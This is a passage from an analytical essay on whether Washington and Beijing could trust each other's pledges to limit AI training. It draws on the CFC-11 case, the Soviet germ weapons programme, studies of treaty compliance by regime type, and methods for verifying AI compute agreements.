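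A later case shows how hard it can be to separate a company's crime from the state's. In March 2025, prosecutors charged eight employees of i-Soon, another Chinese security company, along with two police officers. They alleged that i-Soon sometimes hacked on government orders and sometimes on its own initiative, and then offered the stolen data to dozens of police and state security offices. Most of this was political spying, which the 2015 promise did not cover. But an AI company could likewise train a forbidden model without orders, expecting a ministry to want it.

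### Without a gas to measure

The CFC-11 case suggests that a government with strong command benefits more than others from being told what its companies are doing. Suppose, as before, that the commanding government learns of 60 per cent of company attempts to break an AI pledge and stops all of those. If outsiders alert it in time to half of the attempts it would have missed, it stops 80 per cent, and the chance of any violation falls from 20.8 to 15.4 per cent. The same help would lower the chance of a violation under the open government only from 26.2 to about 25 per cent, because that government already knows about 80 per cent of attempts but can stop only half of them.

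Such alerts would be much harder to produce for AI. CFC-11 drifted across borders to stations that Beijing did not control, and because no country was supposed to be making it, any new source was suspicious. A training run sends no such trace abroad, and a data centre running a forbidden job can look just like one running a legal job. Checks on chips and electricity might partly make up for this, but most would need the host government's cooperation. Otherwise, the warning would probably come from an informant or a foreign intelligence agency. An agency may refuse to show its evidence to protect its source, and Beijing could then dismiss the charge as groundless, as it did in the dispute over distillation.

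Outsiders also measured CFC-11 in the air to check whether China's crackdown had worked. They did not have to rely on its count of raids and fines, which would have explained little of the decline anyway. If Beijing announced that it had punished an AI company for an oversized training run, Washington would not be able to see whether the training had stopped. It should therefore give Beijing less credit for an AI crackdown than it reasonably could for the one on CFC-11.

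Stopping a violation also doesn't undo it. Montzka and colleagues estimate that the illegal production added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the CFC-11 stored in foam and equipment around the world, which will leak for decades. A forbidden AI model would also survive the raid that ended its training if someone had kept a copy, which would fit on a few disks.

Beijing also had little to lose by stopping CFC-11. The foam makers were small and had legal alternatives, and the scandal was embarrassing China in front of the countries that paid for its transition to safer chemicals. Japan warned in Vienna that it might find it difficult to keep paying into the treaty's fund if illegal production continued. Stolen industrial secrets were worth far more to the Chinese state than CFC-11, and the threat of sanctions that had brought Beijing to negotiate in 2015 became less effective once Washington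 was imposing tariffs anyway. A frontier AI model could be worth more still, so a rival should not assume that Beijing would treat a laboratory that built one as it treated a foam maker.

The hacking case is a better guide than the gas case to violations that the leadership itself wants, and it is not encouraging. Victims of hacking can search their own computer records, and security companies are paid to search them. Even with that advantage, which a secret training run would not offer, American investigators took three years to publicly accuse the Chinese government of breaking its promise, though they had found suspicious intrusions within weeks.

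## How a closed state hid its own violation: the Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union could hide its germ weapons more easily than a secretive government can hide its hacking, which leaves traces on victims' computers. Soviet scientists developed and tested the weapons on Soviet soil, and the government that had promised not to make them supplied the laboratories, money and cover stories. Carus (2014), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, calls this possibly "the most serious arms control failure of the Cold War era".

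### A promise without inspectors

President Richard Nixon ended the American germ weapons programme in November 1969. Britain, which had already given up its own, proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) recounts that the British draft included on-site verification and a ban on research, but that Moscow and Washington left both out of the final text they negotiated. The Biological Weapons Convention therefore took effect in March 1975 with no inspection system, and the Soviet Union could veto any complaint to the UN Security Council.

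At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its germ weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) attributes the decision largely to Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of germ weapons, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who wanted Soviet biology to catch up with the West in genetic engineering and knew that the military had money. Ovchinnikov supposedly remarked that the party's Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully fund one weapon.

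The programme eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites. At least seven or eight plants stood ready for wartime production, and together they could have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. The state directed the violation from the start, so this was not a case of a company deceiving a ministry.

### What the staff knew

Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation founded in 1974 that also made vaccines and antibiotics. Its weapons scientists took orders from a directorate of the defence ministry. *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) describes how the government gave every secret activity a "legend", a cover story that explained it as peaceful or defensive. Anyone who found out about work on a dangerous virus would be told it was for a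 vaccine. A regional official who asked what the local institute did would be told that it was defending the country against germ attack, so the details were secret. The story was convincing because the Soviet Union did have a separate defensive programme.

The legends also deceived the staff. Most of the scientists, engineers and technicians didn't know the ultimate purpose of their work. Those who did needed a special clearance and saw only their own part. Biological weapons had a higher secrecy grade than nuclear weapons, which no treaty forbade the Soviet Union to own. The secrecy hindered the work because, according to the Arms Control Association, it kept scientists from sharing practical knowledge within and between institutes. A government that hid an AI project in the same way would probably slow it down too.

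The KGB, the Soviet security service, gave the programme's scientists a reason to stay silent. Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they all had to attend briefings where officers said the United States was secretly doing the same work. Some thought this was a crude appeal to patriotism, but a scientist who believed it would have seen little reason to expose only the Soviet side.

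After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the US Army made the claim easier to believe by using a double agent to persuade Soviet intelligence that an American programme continued in secret. Other officials discovered the operation in 1971 and stopped it. Leitenberg, who later interviewed Soviet officials and scientists, concluded that the operation had not influenced the Soviet decision to cheat.

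American openness did not convince Moscow. The United States destroyed its germ weapons in front of American and foreign reporters. In August 1972, the Soviet health minister toured former weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research centre, and complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officials could still claim that the Americans had moved the work to companies and universities. A rival whose intelligence services have an interest in finding a threat may therefore heavily discount even an open state's pledge.

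Russians can still go to prison for revealing details of secret programmes from before 1992. None of the officers who ran the programme's military side has ever spoken about it except to deny that it existed or was offensive. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* cites the philosopher Charles Pigden, who calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain much by exposing it. The Soviet programme was barely defectible by that measure, because few people knew enough to expose it and those who did risked prison.

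### The deaths in Sverdlovsk

In the spring of 1979, workers at a military plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machines ran for several hours and blew anthrax spores over part of the city. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives the Soviet count as 96 cases and 66 deaths. Nobody knows the true number, because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the army didn't tell local health authorities what they were dealing with, although the authorities might have saved more people if they had known.

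The news took about six months to get out. The National Security Archive, a research group, traces the first report to October 1979, when a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with links to Soviet émigrés mentioned a major germ accident but gave no details. When the United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat.

This was a good cover story because people do catch anthrax from infected animals. In 1988, Soviet doctors presented it to scientists in several American cities. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the American government on germ weapons, found it plausible at the time.

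Meselson later helped to disprove the bad-meat explanation. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a team of American and Russian scientists interviewed survivors and victims' families in the city and mapped where the victims had lived and worked. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) found that most had been in a narrow zone that ran from the military plant to the southern edge of the city. Farther south, livestock had died along the same line, which matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak. Bad meat would have made people ill wherever they had bought it. Meselson called the findings "definitive proof" in The Moscow Times (*Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*).

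Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes hidden from the KGB, and they published their findings once it was safe. In a more open country, they could have published in 1979.

### A visitor to the British embassy

Western governments knew little about the programme as a whole. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who describe American intelligence on the programme in the 1970s as "meager and often of dubious value". This changed in late October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris during a trip to France. His account suggested that the programme was about ten times as large as Western officials had thought.

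In March 1990, the United States and Britain asked Moscow to shut the programme down. Leitenberg counts as many as 15 further appeals by senior officials between May 1990 and July 1991, all of which failed. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied to President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher that the programme existed, though Politburo papers prove that he knew about it. Hoffman (2010) published internal documents in which Soviet leaders debated the cover-up.

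Moscow let American and British experts visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Before they arrived, staff had sterilised the production tanks and stripped laboratories of equipment. Their hosts answered questions with evasions and denials, but a laboratory worker at a virus institute in Siberia admitted that the institute was working with smallpox.

That December, a Soviet delegation toured former American weapons sites in return. Its members included Kanatjan Alibekov, the first deputy chief of Biopreparat, who had long believed that the Americans were cheating too. He found no sign of a weapons programme, resigned soon after he got home, and moved to the United States in 1992. His later memoir, *Biohazard*, published under the name Ken Alibek, describes more than forty sites and the involvement of nearly every important Soviet institution. American openness thus helped win over a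 senior insider, but this came nearly 20 years after the health minister's tour.

In 1992, under American pressure, Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the offensive programme had existed and continued until that March. He also blamed the military for the deaths in Sverdlovsk, where he had been the regional party chief in 1979. Yeltsin promised to close the programme and dismiss the officials who had run it, but they kept their jobs. After more scientists defected, Washington and London said in September that the work was still going on. Russia then agreed to open its military laboratories to visitors, but its negotiators dragged out the talks until they ended in 1996. The three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014, and Russian officials were again denying that an offensive programme had ever existed.

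Command had hidden the violation very well, but it was much less useful to a leader who wanted to end it. Leitenberg writes that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo, and that Yeltsin apparently thought a decree would be enough. The argument from command assumes that a leader who wants to keep a pledge can make others obey. Companies, which have no troops or secret laboratories protected by military rank, are more likely to obey than the armed forces. If China's army ran a forbidden AI project, a Chinese leader who wanted to stop it might depend on the officers in charge for information about it.

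### One defector in 950,000 person-years

These events allow a rough comparison with the leak rates Grimes derived from exposed American secrets. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their 2012 history of the programme, put its staff at 65,000 scientists, engineers and support workers. Pasechnik defected about 14.6 years after the convention entered into force. Multiplying the staff by the years gives about 950,000 person-years of work for one decisive leak.

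The comparison below is this text's own. It applies the same division to Grimes's three cases, using his headcounts and durations.

| Secret | People | Years | Decisive leaks per million person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet germ weapons | 65,000 | 14.6 | 1.1 |
| PRISM surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 5.6 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 6.0 |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 333 |

Grimes's own method, which assumes an even chance of exposure, would give a rate of about 0.75 per million for the Soviet programme, compared with 4.1 for PRISM. The Soviet rate is about a fifth of the PRISM rate by either method.

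The headcount is the weakest part of the calculation. The programme grew after 1975, so its average staff was probably well below 65,000. An average of half that would double the Soviet leak rate. Estimates of the total staff also differ. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports Alibek's estimate of about 70,000, while the Federation of American Scientists has given a range of 25,000 to 32,000. With a staff of 25,000, the rate would be 2.7 leaks per million person-years.

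The number of these people who knew the secret matters even more. Alibek counted about 9,000 scientists and engineers at Biopreparat. If only they could have exposed the programme, the rate rises to 7.6, above the PRISM rate. But the PRISM headcount also includes people who didn't know the secret. The comparison is fair only if roughly the same share of people knew in both cases, and nobody has measured either share.

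Luck could also explain the difference, because each rate rests on a single leak. The Soviet secret lasted 5.3 times as many person-years as PRISM. If Soviet and American insiders had been equally likely to talk, there would still be about a 16 per cent chance of a ratio at least that high.

All four rates are too high because the table omits secrets that never came out. The Soviet rate is probably inflated more, since a closed state can keep more of its secrets permanently. The real gap may therefore be wider than the table shows, but no one can calculate by how much.

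What counts as a leak is also debatable. If the newspaper report of October 1979 counted, the Soviet rate would be about 3.4, not far below the PRISM rate. But that report followed an accident and did not end the secret. To expose such a secret, a source has to know enough to be believed. Pasechnik did because he ran an institute, and he could reach an embassy because his government let him travel. Beijing has advised leading AI researchers to stay away from the United States, which makes a similar defection less likely.

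The time to exposure may be more useful to a rival than the rate per person. The three democratic secrets described earlier, including the American germ research, implied a 22 per cent chance of exposure within a year. The Soviet secret lasted 14.6 years, which implies a chance of less than 7 per cent by the same calculation. The earlier illustration assumed 60 and 20 per cent, which would be about right over three and a half to four years but are far too high for one.

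This correction counts more against the open state. With the illustration's other numbers unchanged, the chance of an undetected violation within a year becomes 12.7 per cent in the open state and 11.2 per cent in the commanding one, which reverses their order. The open state is still about three times as likely to expose its government's cheating, but when both chances are small, that advantage matters less than the commanding state's control over its companies. A rival that can wait five years benefits much more from openness, because the chance of exposure rises to 71 per cent in the open state and 29 per cent in the commanding one.

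### Suspicion without consequences

Some would reply that the West's problem was not a lack of information. American officials suspected a military accident within a year of the Sverdlovsk deaths. In January 1984, President Ronald Reagan told Congress that the Soviet Union was violating the convention. An October 1986 memo, *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979 and Soviet Compliance*, mentions numerous American protests about the outbreak, but the programme continued despite these protests and Reagan's accusation.

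Even after Pasechnik had removed most of the doubt, the American and British governments made their case in private because they needed Gorbachev's cooperation on German reunification and on cuts in other weapons. The Allies who tolerated German rearmament in the 1920s had also put other priorities first. By keeping their case private, the two democracies helped a closed state hide its violation, and the public did not learn Pasechnik's name and story until 1994.

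The reply is partly right, but it confuses suspicion with proof. Before 1989, an informed person could reasonably doubt the American charges, as Meselson did. Reagan's administration had also accused the Soviet Union of supplying a poison known as "yellow rain" to its allies in Southeast Asia, but Meselson and other scientists concluded that the samples were bee droppings. Pasechnik could name institutes and describe their work, which gave the two governments grounds to ask for visits. Later defectors helped them extract the promise to open the military laboratories. The West got no admission until it had detected the programme, though detection was not enough to end it.

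A warning might be more useful for AI. The United States had no wish to make germ weapons again, so it could respond to the Soviet violation only by protesting or by withholding cooperation that it also wanted. A country that has paused its AI training can respond to a violation by resuming training. But if it did so based on one defector's account, it would have to reveal what the defector had said or look like the side that had broken the agreement.

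## Whether democracies have kept their agreements better

One Soviet programme and three secrets kept by democracies are too few to show which kind of government usually keeps its word. Since the 1990s, political scientists have tried to answer the question by collecting large numbers of alliances, disputes or treaty obligations, sorting the governments involved by type, and counting how often each type failed to keep its word. Their results conflict, largely because they count different things as keeping an agreement.

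### Leaders who pay at home

The usual case for democracies rests on audience costs, the political damage leaders suffer at home for backing down from a public commitment. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a contest in which each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. Audience costs rise as the crisis continues. A leader who is bluffing would therefore back down early, so one who keeps going has shown the enemy a real willingness to fight. Fearon suggested that democratic leaders probably face higher audience costs and can send clearer signals.

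Some of this also applies to promises. A president who signed a ceiling on training runs and then openly let an American company exceed it could expect attacks from opponents. But voters can punish only a breach they know about and object to, so audience costs make exposure more damaging to a leader but not more likely.

Open politics may also let foreigners judge a government's intentions in advance. Beijing can follow American hearings, budgets and opinion polls. If an opposition party supports a pledge it could win votes by attacking, the pledge will probably survive an election. American officials have much less information of this kind about China.

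Jessica Weeks, a political scientist, replied in 2008 that many autocrats also face a domestic audience that can punish them. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues in the Soviet leadership removed him in 1964 after securing the KGB's support, and nearly all of them kept their posts. Colleagues can do this when the leader doesn't personally control their careers or the security services. A personalist dictator controls both, so he has little to fear from them.

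Weeks tested the idea on military disputes from 1946 to 1999. A threatened state that responded with a threat or force of its own had probably not taken the original threat very seriously. Allowing for relative power, distance and other factors, Weeks estimated the chance of such a response at about 27 per cent for threats from either stable democracies or single-party states, 44 per cent for those from new democracies and 48 per cent for those from personalist dictators.

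China has long counted as a single-party state in such data, but the label may be out of date. Xi had the two-term limit on the presidency abolished in 2018. In October 2025, the party expelled nine senior officers, including one of the two vice-chairmen of the commission that runs the armed forces. If nobody around Xi can safely punish him for breaking a promise, a domestic audience adds little to the credibility of Beijing's promises.

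Threats are an imperfect stand-in for promises, though, and even the evidence on threats is disputed. Gibler and Hutchison (2011) point out that democracies rarely have quarrels over territory, the kind most likely to end in war, so their leaders can choose which crises to take a stand in. Comparisons that ignore this are probably biased. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, found that audience costs depend on press freedom and the rules for removing a leader, as well as on the type of regime. A country can therefore remain a democracy while its leaders come to face weaker penalties for breaking promises. This is one reason for a rival to watch the recent decline in American scores for press freedom and legislative oversight.

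Openness can also mislead. The Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information* summarises a 1999 study by Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord of seven crises between 1812 and 1969. Neither side wanted war in any of them, but four led to war, and Finel and Lord concluded that openness had often made matters worse. In 1967, there was so much Israeli news that Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, could find support for whatever he already believed. Reports of a divided Israeli public encouraged him to think he could safely prolong the crisis. In 1898, during a dispute over the upper Nile, British and French newspapers played up every belligerent remark while the two governments negotiated in secret.

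An analyst in Beijing who already expects Washington to cheat can likewise seize on Bessent's remark that American laboratories need to keep their lead, and ignore Amodei's call for a law to slow them down.

### Alliances that last and allies that fight

Much of the early statistical work measured how readily governments cooperate, which is easier to observe than whether they keep their promises. *Beneath the Surface* (Davis and Leeds 1999) examined the whole range of friendly and hostile acts between states from 1953 to 1978 and concluded that domestic institutions affect much more than the decision to go to war. *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation* (Leeds 1999) argued that governments differ both in how credibly they can commit themselves and in how easily they can adjust when circumstances change, so cooperation depends on which kinds of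 government are paired. It found that a democracy and an autocracy, the pairing Washington and Beijing form today, cooperated less readily than two governments of the same kind.

Alliances provide a more direct test because they are written promises. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel 2009) examines whether members of bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001 left before the agreed date when a new leader took over with the support of different groups in society. Such changes were associated with early exits in nondemocratic states but had no effect on the probability of one in democracies. This contradicts the common worry that elections make democracies unreliable, and it casts doubt on the assumption that an autocracy's commitments outlast its leader.

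Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, found, however, that democracies were less likely than other states to join the fighting when an ally went to war. They attribute this to democratic politics, in which most voters find it too much trouble to follow foreign policy, organised interest groups have more influence than their numbers would suggest, and a new government may not want to keep its predecessor's promises. For the same reasons, they argue, democracies have more to gain than other states from putting a commitment in writing.

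Both results can be true, because an alliance can stay in force for decades without anyone calling on it. When a state does call on its allies, they often fail to help. FFI, Norway's defence research institute, concludes that recent studies have found a low rate of fulfilment. Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann, for example, calculated in 2018 that states had honoured about half of the alliance commitments tested by war between 1816 and 2003, and only about 22 per cent of those tested after 1945.

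Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences*, offer an explanation for why democracies nevertheless look reliable. Democracies cluster in regions such as western Europe, where neighbours have settled their worst disputes, so few of their alliances ever face a test. Once Nieman and Gibler account for how dangerous a country's surroundings are, democracies prove no more reliable than other states. Any ally is more likely to break its word in more dangerous surroundings, and they cite democratic France's abandonment of Czechoslovakia in 1938. An AI pledge between Washington and Beijing would be a promise between rivals in a tense part of the world, so the good record of democracies in peaceful regions gives Beijing little reassurance.

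A rival also can't learn much about secret violations from alliances, because an ally's failure to send troops is public, unlike a government's breach of a limit on AI training.

### Money, dictators and nuclear weapons

In a 2000 study of compliance with International Monetary Fund rules, Beth Simmons separated the effects of democracy and the rule of law, which usually go together. Members that accept Article VIII of the Fund's charter promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade or use several exchange rates at once. Governments with a strong rule of law, as rated by a company that advises investors, were more likely to keep that promise. Democracy didn't help, and with the rule of law held constant, more democratic governments were if anything more likely to break it.

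Simmons's result suggests that a rival should put more trust in courts that can bind a government than in elections. But judges need a law to apply, so a ceiling on training runs would have to be in a statute, not just a communiqué. A company's competitors or a state attorney general might then be able to sue, depending on how Congress drafted the statute.

Autocracies differ among themselves at least as much as they differ from democracies. Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez (2014) used computer-sorted news reports of dealings between states from 1990 to 2004 and found that single-party governments were more cooperative than personalist ones. In *Can you trust a dictator*, Chyzh (2014) studied both whether states sign treaties and whether they comply with them. Among autocracies, only party-based regimes dominated by one person, whose leaders Chyzh calls bosses, clearly did worse than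 democracies. They were more likely to sign agreements and less likely to keep them.

Chyzh also found that every type of government, including democracies, was less likely to comply when its partner was a boss. A reputation for cheating can therefore make the other side's pledge less credible too. If Washington decided that Xi had become a boss, Beijing would have reason to trust Washington less.

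Arms control has too few known breaches for this kind of statistical analysis, but the nuclear cases fit the same pattern. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency has formally found six countries in breach of their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. All six were autocracies when they did the hidden work, and several were highly personalist. If autocracies made up 60 per cent of the countries under inspection and breaches occurred among them at random, the chance that all six would be autocracies would be 0.6^6, or about 5 per cent. Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks likewise found in 2014 that personalist dictators were considerably more likely than other leaders to seek nuclear weapons.

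The count of breaches depends partly on how the International Atomic Energy Agency's board treats states friendly to its members. In 2004, South Korea, a democracy, admitted that scientists at a state laboratory had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. The government said it had not known, which would make this the equivalent of an AI company violating an agreement without its government's knowledge. The board expressed serious concern but made no formal finding of a breach.

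### Signing what one already means to do

India and Israel are not on the list of violators because they never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan did join, but they had American protection and less need of a bomb. A good record of compliance may show only that countries that expected to break a treaty stayed out of it.

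George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that governments comply with most treaties because most treaties require little that governments wouldn't have done anyway. When a treaty requires a real sacrifice, its members are tempted to cheat, and it needs stronger enforcement. If Washington and Beijing held every AI dialogue they have announced, on time, for five years, that record would be little evidence of whether either would obey a ceiling on training.

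Selection can even reverse a comparison. In an invented example, 100 democracies and 100 autocracies sign a treaty. Fifteen of the democracies and 40 of the autocracies are tempted to do what it forbids, and ten of those democracies and 20 of those autocracies break it. Democracies have the better overall record, at 90 per cent compliance against 80, but two-thirds of the tempted democracies cheated, compared with half of the tempted autocracies. Both the United States and China are plainly tempted by more powerful AI, so a rival needs the record of tempted governments, which the studies seldom isolate.

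Jana von Stein showed in 2005 how much selection can matter. She reanalysed Simmons's data with a method that allowed for the conditions, including unmeasured ones, that lead a government to accept Article VIII. The commitment itself then seemed to do little to restrain governments. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied that a substantial effect remained when they compared signatories with similar countries that hadn't signed. Nuclear treaties may also have an effect of their own. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for selection in 2016 and still found that joining the nonproliferation treaty made a country less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

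Democratic leaders have another reason to be selective about their promises. Leaders who expect to suffer for breaking a promise should make only promises they expect to keep. A cautious American pledge with many exceptions might therefore deserve more confidence than a sweeping one, although it would give Beijing less.

Like the lists of exposed secrets, these records leave out violations that nobody noticed or complained about, which favours autocracies. According to figures published in 2013, foreign investors had taken Canada to arbitration 15 times and Mexico 19 times, but never Belarus or Qatar. This is weak evidence that investors' rights are safer in Belarus than in Canada. Selection probably makes democracies look better than they are, and missing violations probably do the same for autocracies, but nobody has measured both effects well enough to correct for them.

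### Leaving in the open

A government can also abandon an agreement without violating it, by announcing that it is leaving. The United States did this three times in three years. When a government withdraws openly, its rival doesn't need a whistleblower to find out, and can resume its own work without being accused of cheating.

In May 2018, President Trump left the 2015 deal in which Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the main limits. Barack Obama had never submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty, and in March 2015, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could cancel it "with the stroke of a pen". Iran therefore had more than three years' warning because American politics was open. Audience costs did not save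 the deal, because Trump had campaigned against it and many of his supporters would have blamed him for staying in.

The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), signed in 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The United States gave the required six months' notice in February 2019 and left on 2 August. Sixteen days later, it tested a ground-launched missile that flew more than 500 kilometres. The treaty allowed research, and Congress had authorised money for research on such a missile in 2017, so the notice period gave Russia less time than it seemed to. Similarly, a country planning to leave an AI agreement could buy chips and build data centres while still keeping to the ceiling, then begin a huge training run on the day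 its notice expired.

The Open Skies treaty let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. A law passed in December 2019 required the Trump administration to tell Congress 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal. The administration gave notice in May 2020 without doing so, and the United States left that November. Joe Biden had criticised the decision as a candidate but decided not to rejoin as president, so a rival can't count on an election to reverse a withdrawal.

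These exits don't all deserve the same weight. LeVeck and Narang (2017), in *How International Reputation Matters*, argue that a past violation is a useful guide to future conduct only if it helps separate reliable partners from unreliable ones. Their point applies to withdrawals too. Even a reliable government might leave a treaty that its partner had broken, so if the charge against Russia was true, the INF exit is fairly weak evidence about American promises. The Iran exit is stronger evidence, since inspectors had found Iran in compliance.

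Autocracies also leave openly. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nonproliferation treaty in 2003, and Russia suspended its participation in its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023. But a closed government that wants to escape a limit can more easily stay in the agreement and cheat. The United States may therefore have left some agreements that it would have secretly violated if its government were more closed. Those exits damaged the agreements but were less dangerous to rivals than undetected violations would have been.

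It is uncertain whether the three exits mark a lasting change. *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) returned to the effect of new leaders on foreign policy. In *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, an interview about the book, Mattes (2023) discussed the changes from Obama to Trump to Biden and maintained that democracies' foreign policies are steadier than people think. In Rice University's *New Rice book*, Leeds described Brexit and some of Trump's decisions as possible exceptions, but wondered whether polarisation and weakening democratic institutions might change the pattern. Both spoke before Trump returned to office in 2025.

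The answer matters a great deal for a long agreement. During a ten-year pledge signed at the end of 2026, new presidential terms would begin in January 2029 and January 2033. If each new term brought a one in ten chance of withdrawal, the pledge would have a 19 per cent chance of ending early. If each brought a one in four chance, that figure would be 44 per cent. Both figures are much larger than the gap of a few percentage points between open and commanding states in most of the earlier calculations, although those covered secret violations in a single year.

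### Two countries and a hundred averages

The statistical studies report averages across dozens of countries, but a rival in an AI agreement has to judge a single country. The United States and China may both be far from the average for their type of government. Few democracies are powerful enough to expect little harm from leaving a treaty, and no other single-party state has an AI industry like China's.

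An average is a reasonable starting point, but a rival should revise it readily in light of a country's own record. Suppose, using invented numbers, that studies had shown that democracies break or leave 10 per cent of comparable agreements and single-party states 15 per cent, and that a rival gave each average as much weight as 20 agreements with the country itself. If the democracy had then left three of its last ten agreements, the rival's estimate for it would rise to five in 30, or 17 per cent. If the single-party state had broken one of its last ten, its estimate would fall to four in 30, or 13 per cent. But if the single-party state had also committed two violations that nobody had discovered, counting them would raise its figure to 20 per cent and reverse the order again. Ten agreements is about as much evidence as a rival can hope for, and one or two cases can change its conclusion.

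The comparative evidence therefore gives Washington and Beijing little reason to discount each other's pledges because of regime type alone. Beijing should ask whether an American pledge is in a statute, whether both parties support it, and how much notice a president must give before leaving. Washington should ask whether anyone in the Chinese leadership could punish Xi for breaking his word, and who would take over the commitment after him. Xi is 73, so he would be 83 at the end of a ten-year agreement, and the alliance data from Leeds and colleagues suggest that a successor with different backers could be a greater danger to it than an ordinary change of president in Washington.

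## How inspection changes the weight of openness and command

If the United States and China could inspect each other's data centres, each would have its own evidence and less need to study the other's politics. Without inspection, a rival relies on American reporters to reveal what happens in laboratories it cannot search, and on Chinese ministries to supervise companies it cannot supervise itself. How much openness and command would still matter with inspection depends on what inspectors can find and whether they need the inspected government's help.

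*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into four questions: whether a declared data centre ran the job its owner reported, whether that job respected the agreed limit, whether the data centre also ran anything its owner left out, and whether anyone has a hidden data centre. The available methods work much better for some of these questions than for others.

### What a rival could see

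The most detailed evidence would come from the AI chips. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, and that software could make the chip sign a record of the code and data it used. A related feature, Confidential Computing, could let a rival test a model without being able to copy it. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this on a small scale with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. But researchers have often broken such features. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Intel counted 55 flaws in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. Owners usually can't repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about $120 billion. Each government would also have to trust chips that the other side's companies may have designed.

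Separate monitoring devices avoid some of these problems, because both governments can examine a simple design before anyone installs it. A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between chips, and a power sensor shows how hard the chips are working. Analysts then rerun random pieces of the declared job and look for computing that the declaration doesn't explain. They could do this in a small, jointly guarded data centre, where the rival supplies and operates the chips and the inspected country limits what information leaves the building.

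A state could hide a small job within the margin of error of such devices, and precise monitoring might require millions of them, one for every chip. They are also at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers only a schematic design for a tap that both sides could trust, and does not cover hidden data centres.

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that governments could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. This forecast is fairly hopeful because they deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. But they expected verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even after those five years.

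Chinese and Western researchers reached a cautious joint position in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper from the Safe AI Forum (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper discusses checks based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It finds that the methods vary in maturity and that both countries need more research and testing to identify arrangements they could accept. The paper shows that specialists from the two countries can discuss the subject together, but not that either government would admit inspectors.

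Human inspectors could start much sooner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as "currently deployable", although inspection takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. An inspector can count chips and look for hidden rooms, but can't see what the chips are computing. Governments could practise on existing export controls, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests. They could inspect sites in person or by video, and could also ask a buyer at short notice to send back a chip. A buyer who had smuggled that chip to someone else would struggle to return it.

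Inspectors can also question staff, and Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention already grants this right. Unlike whistleblowing, interviews can work even when nobody wants to reveal anything, because people who lie about the same project may contradict one another. Scher suggests that the interviewee's own government might oversee the conversation to prevent misconduct by the inspectors. In a closed state, an engineer could then have to answer in front of the official they fear most.

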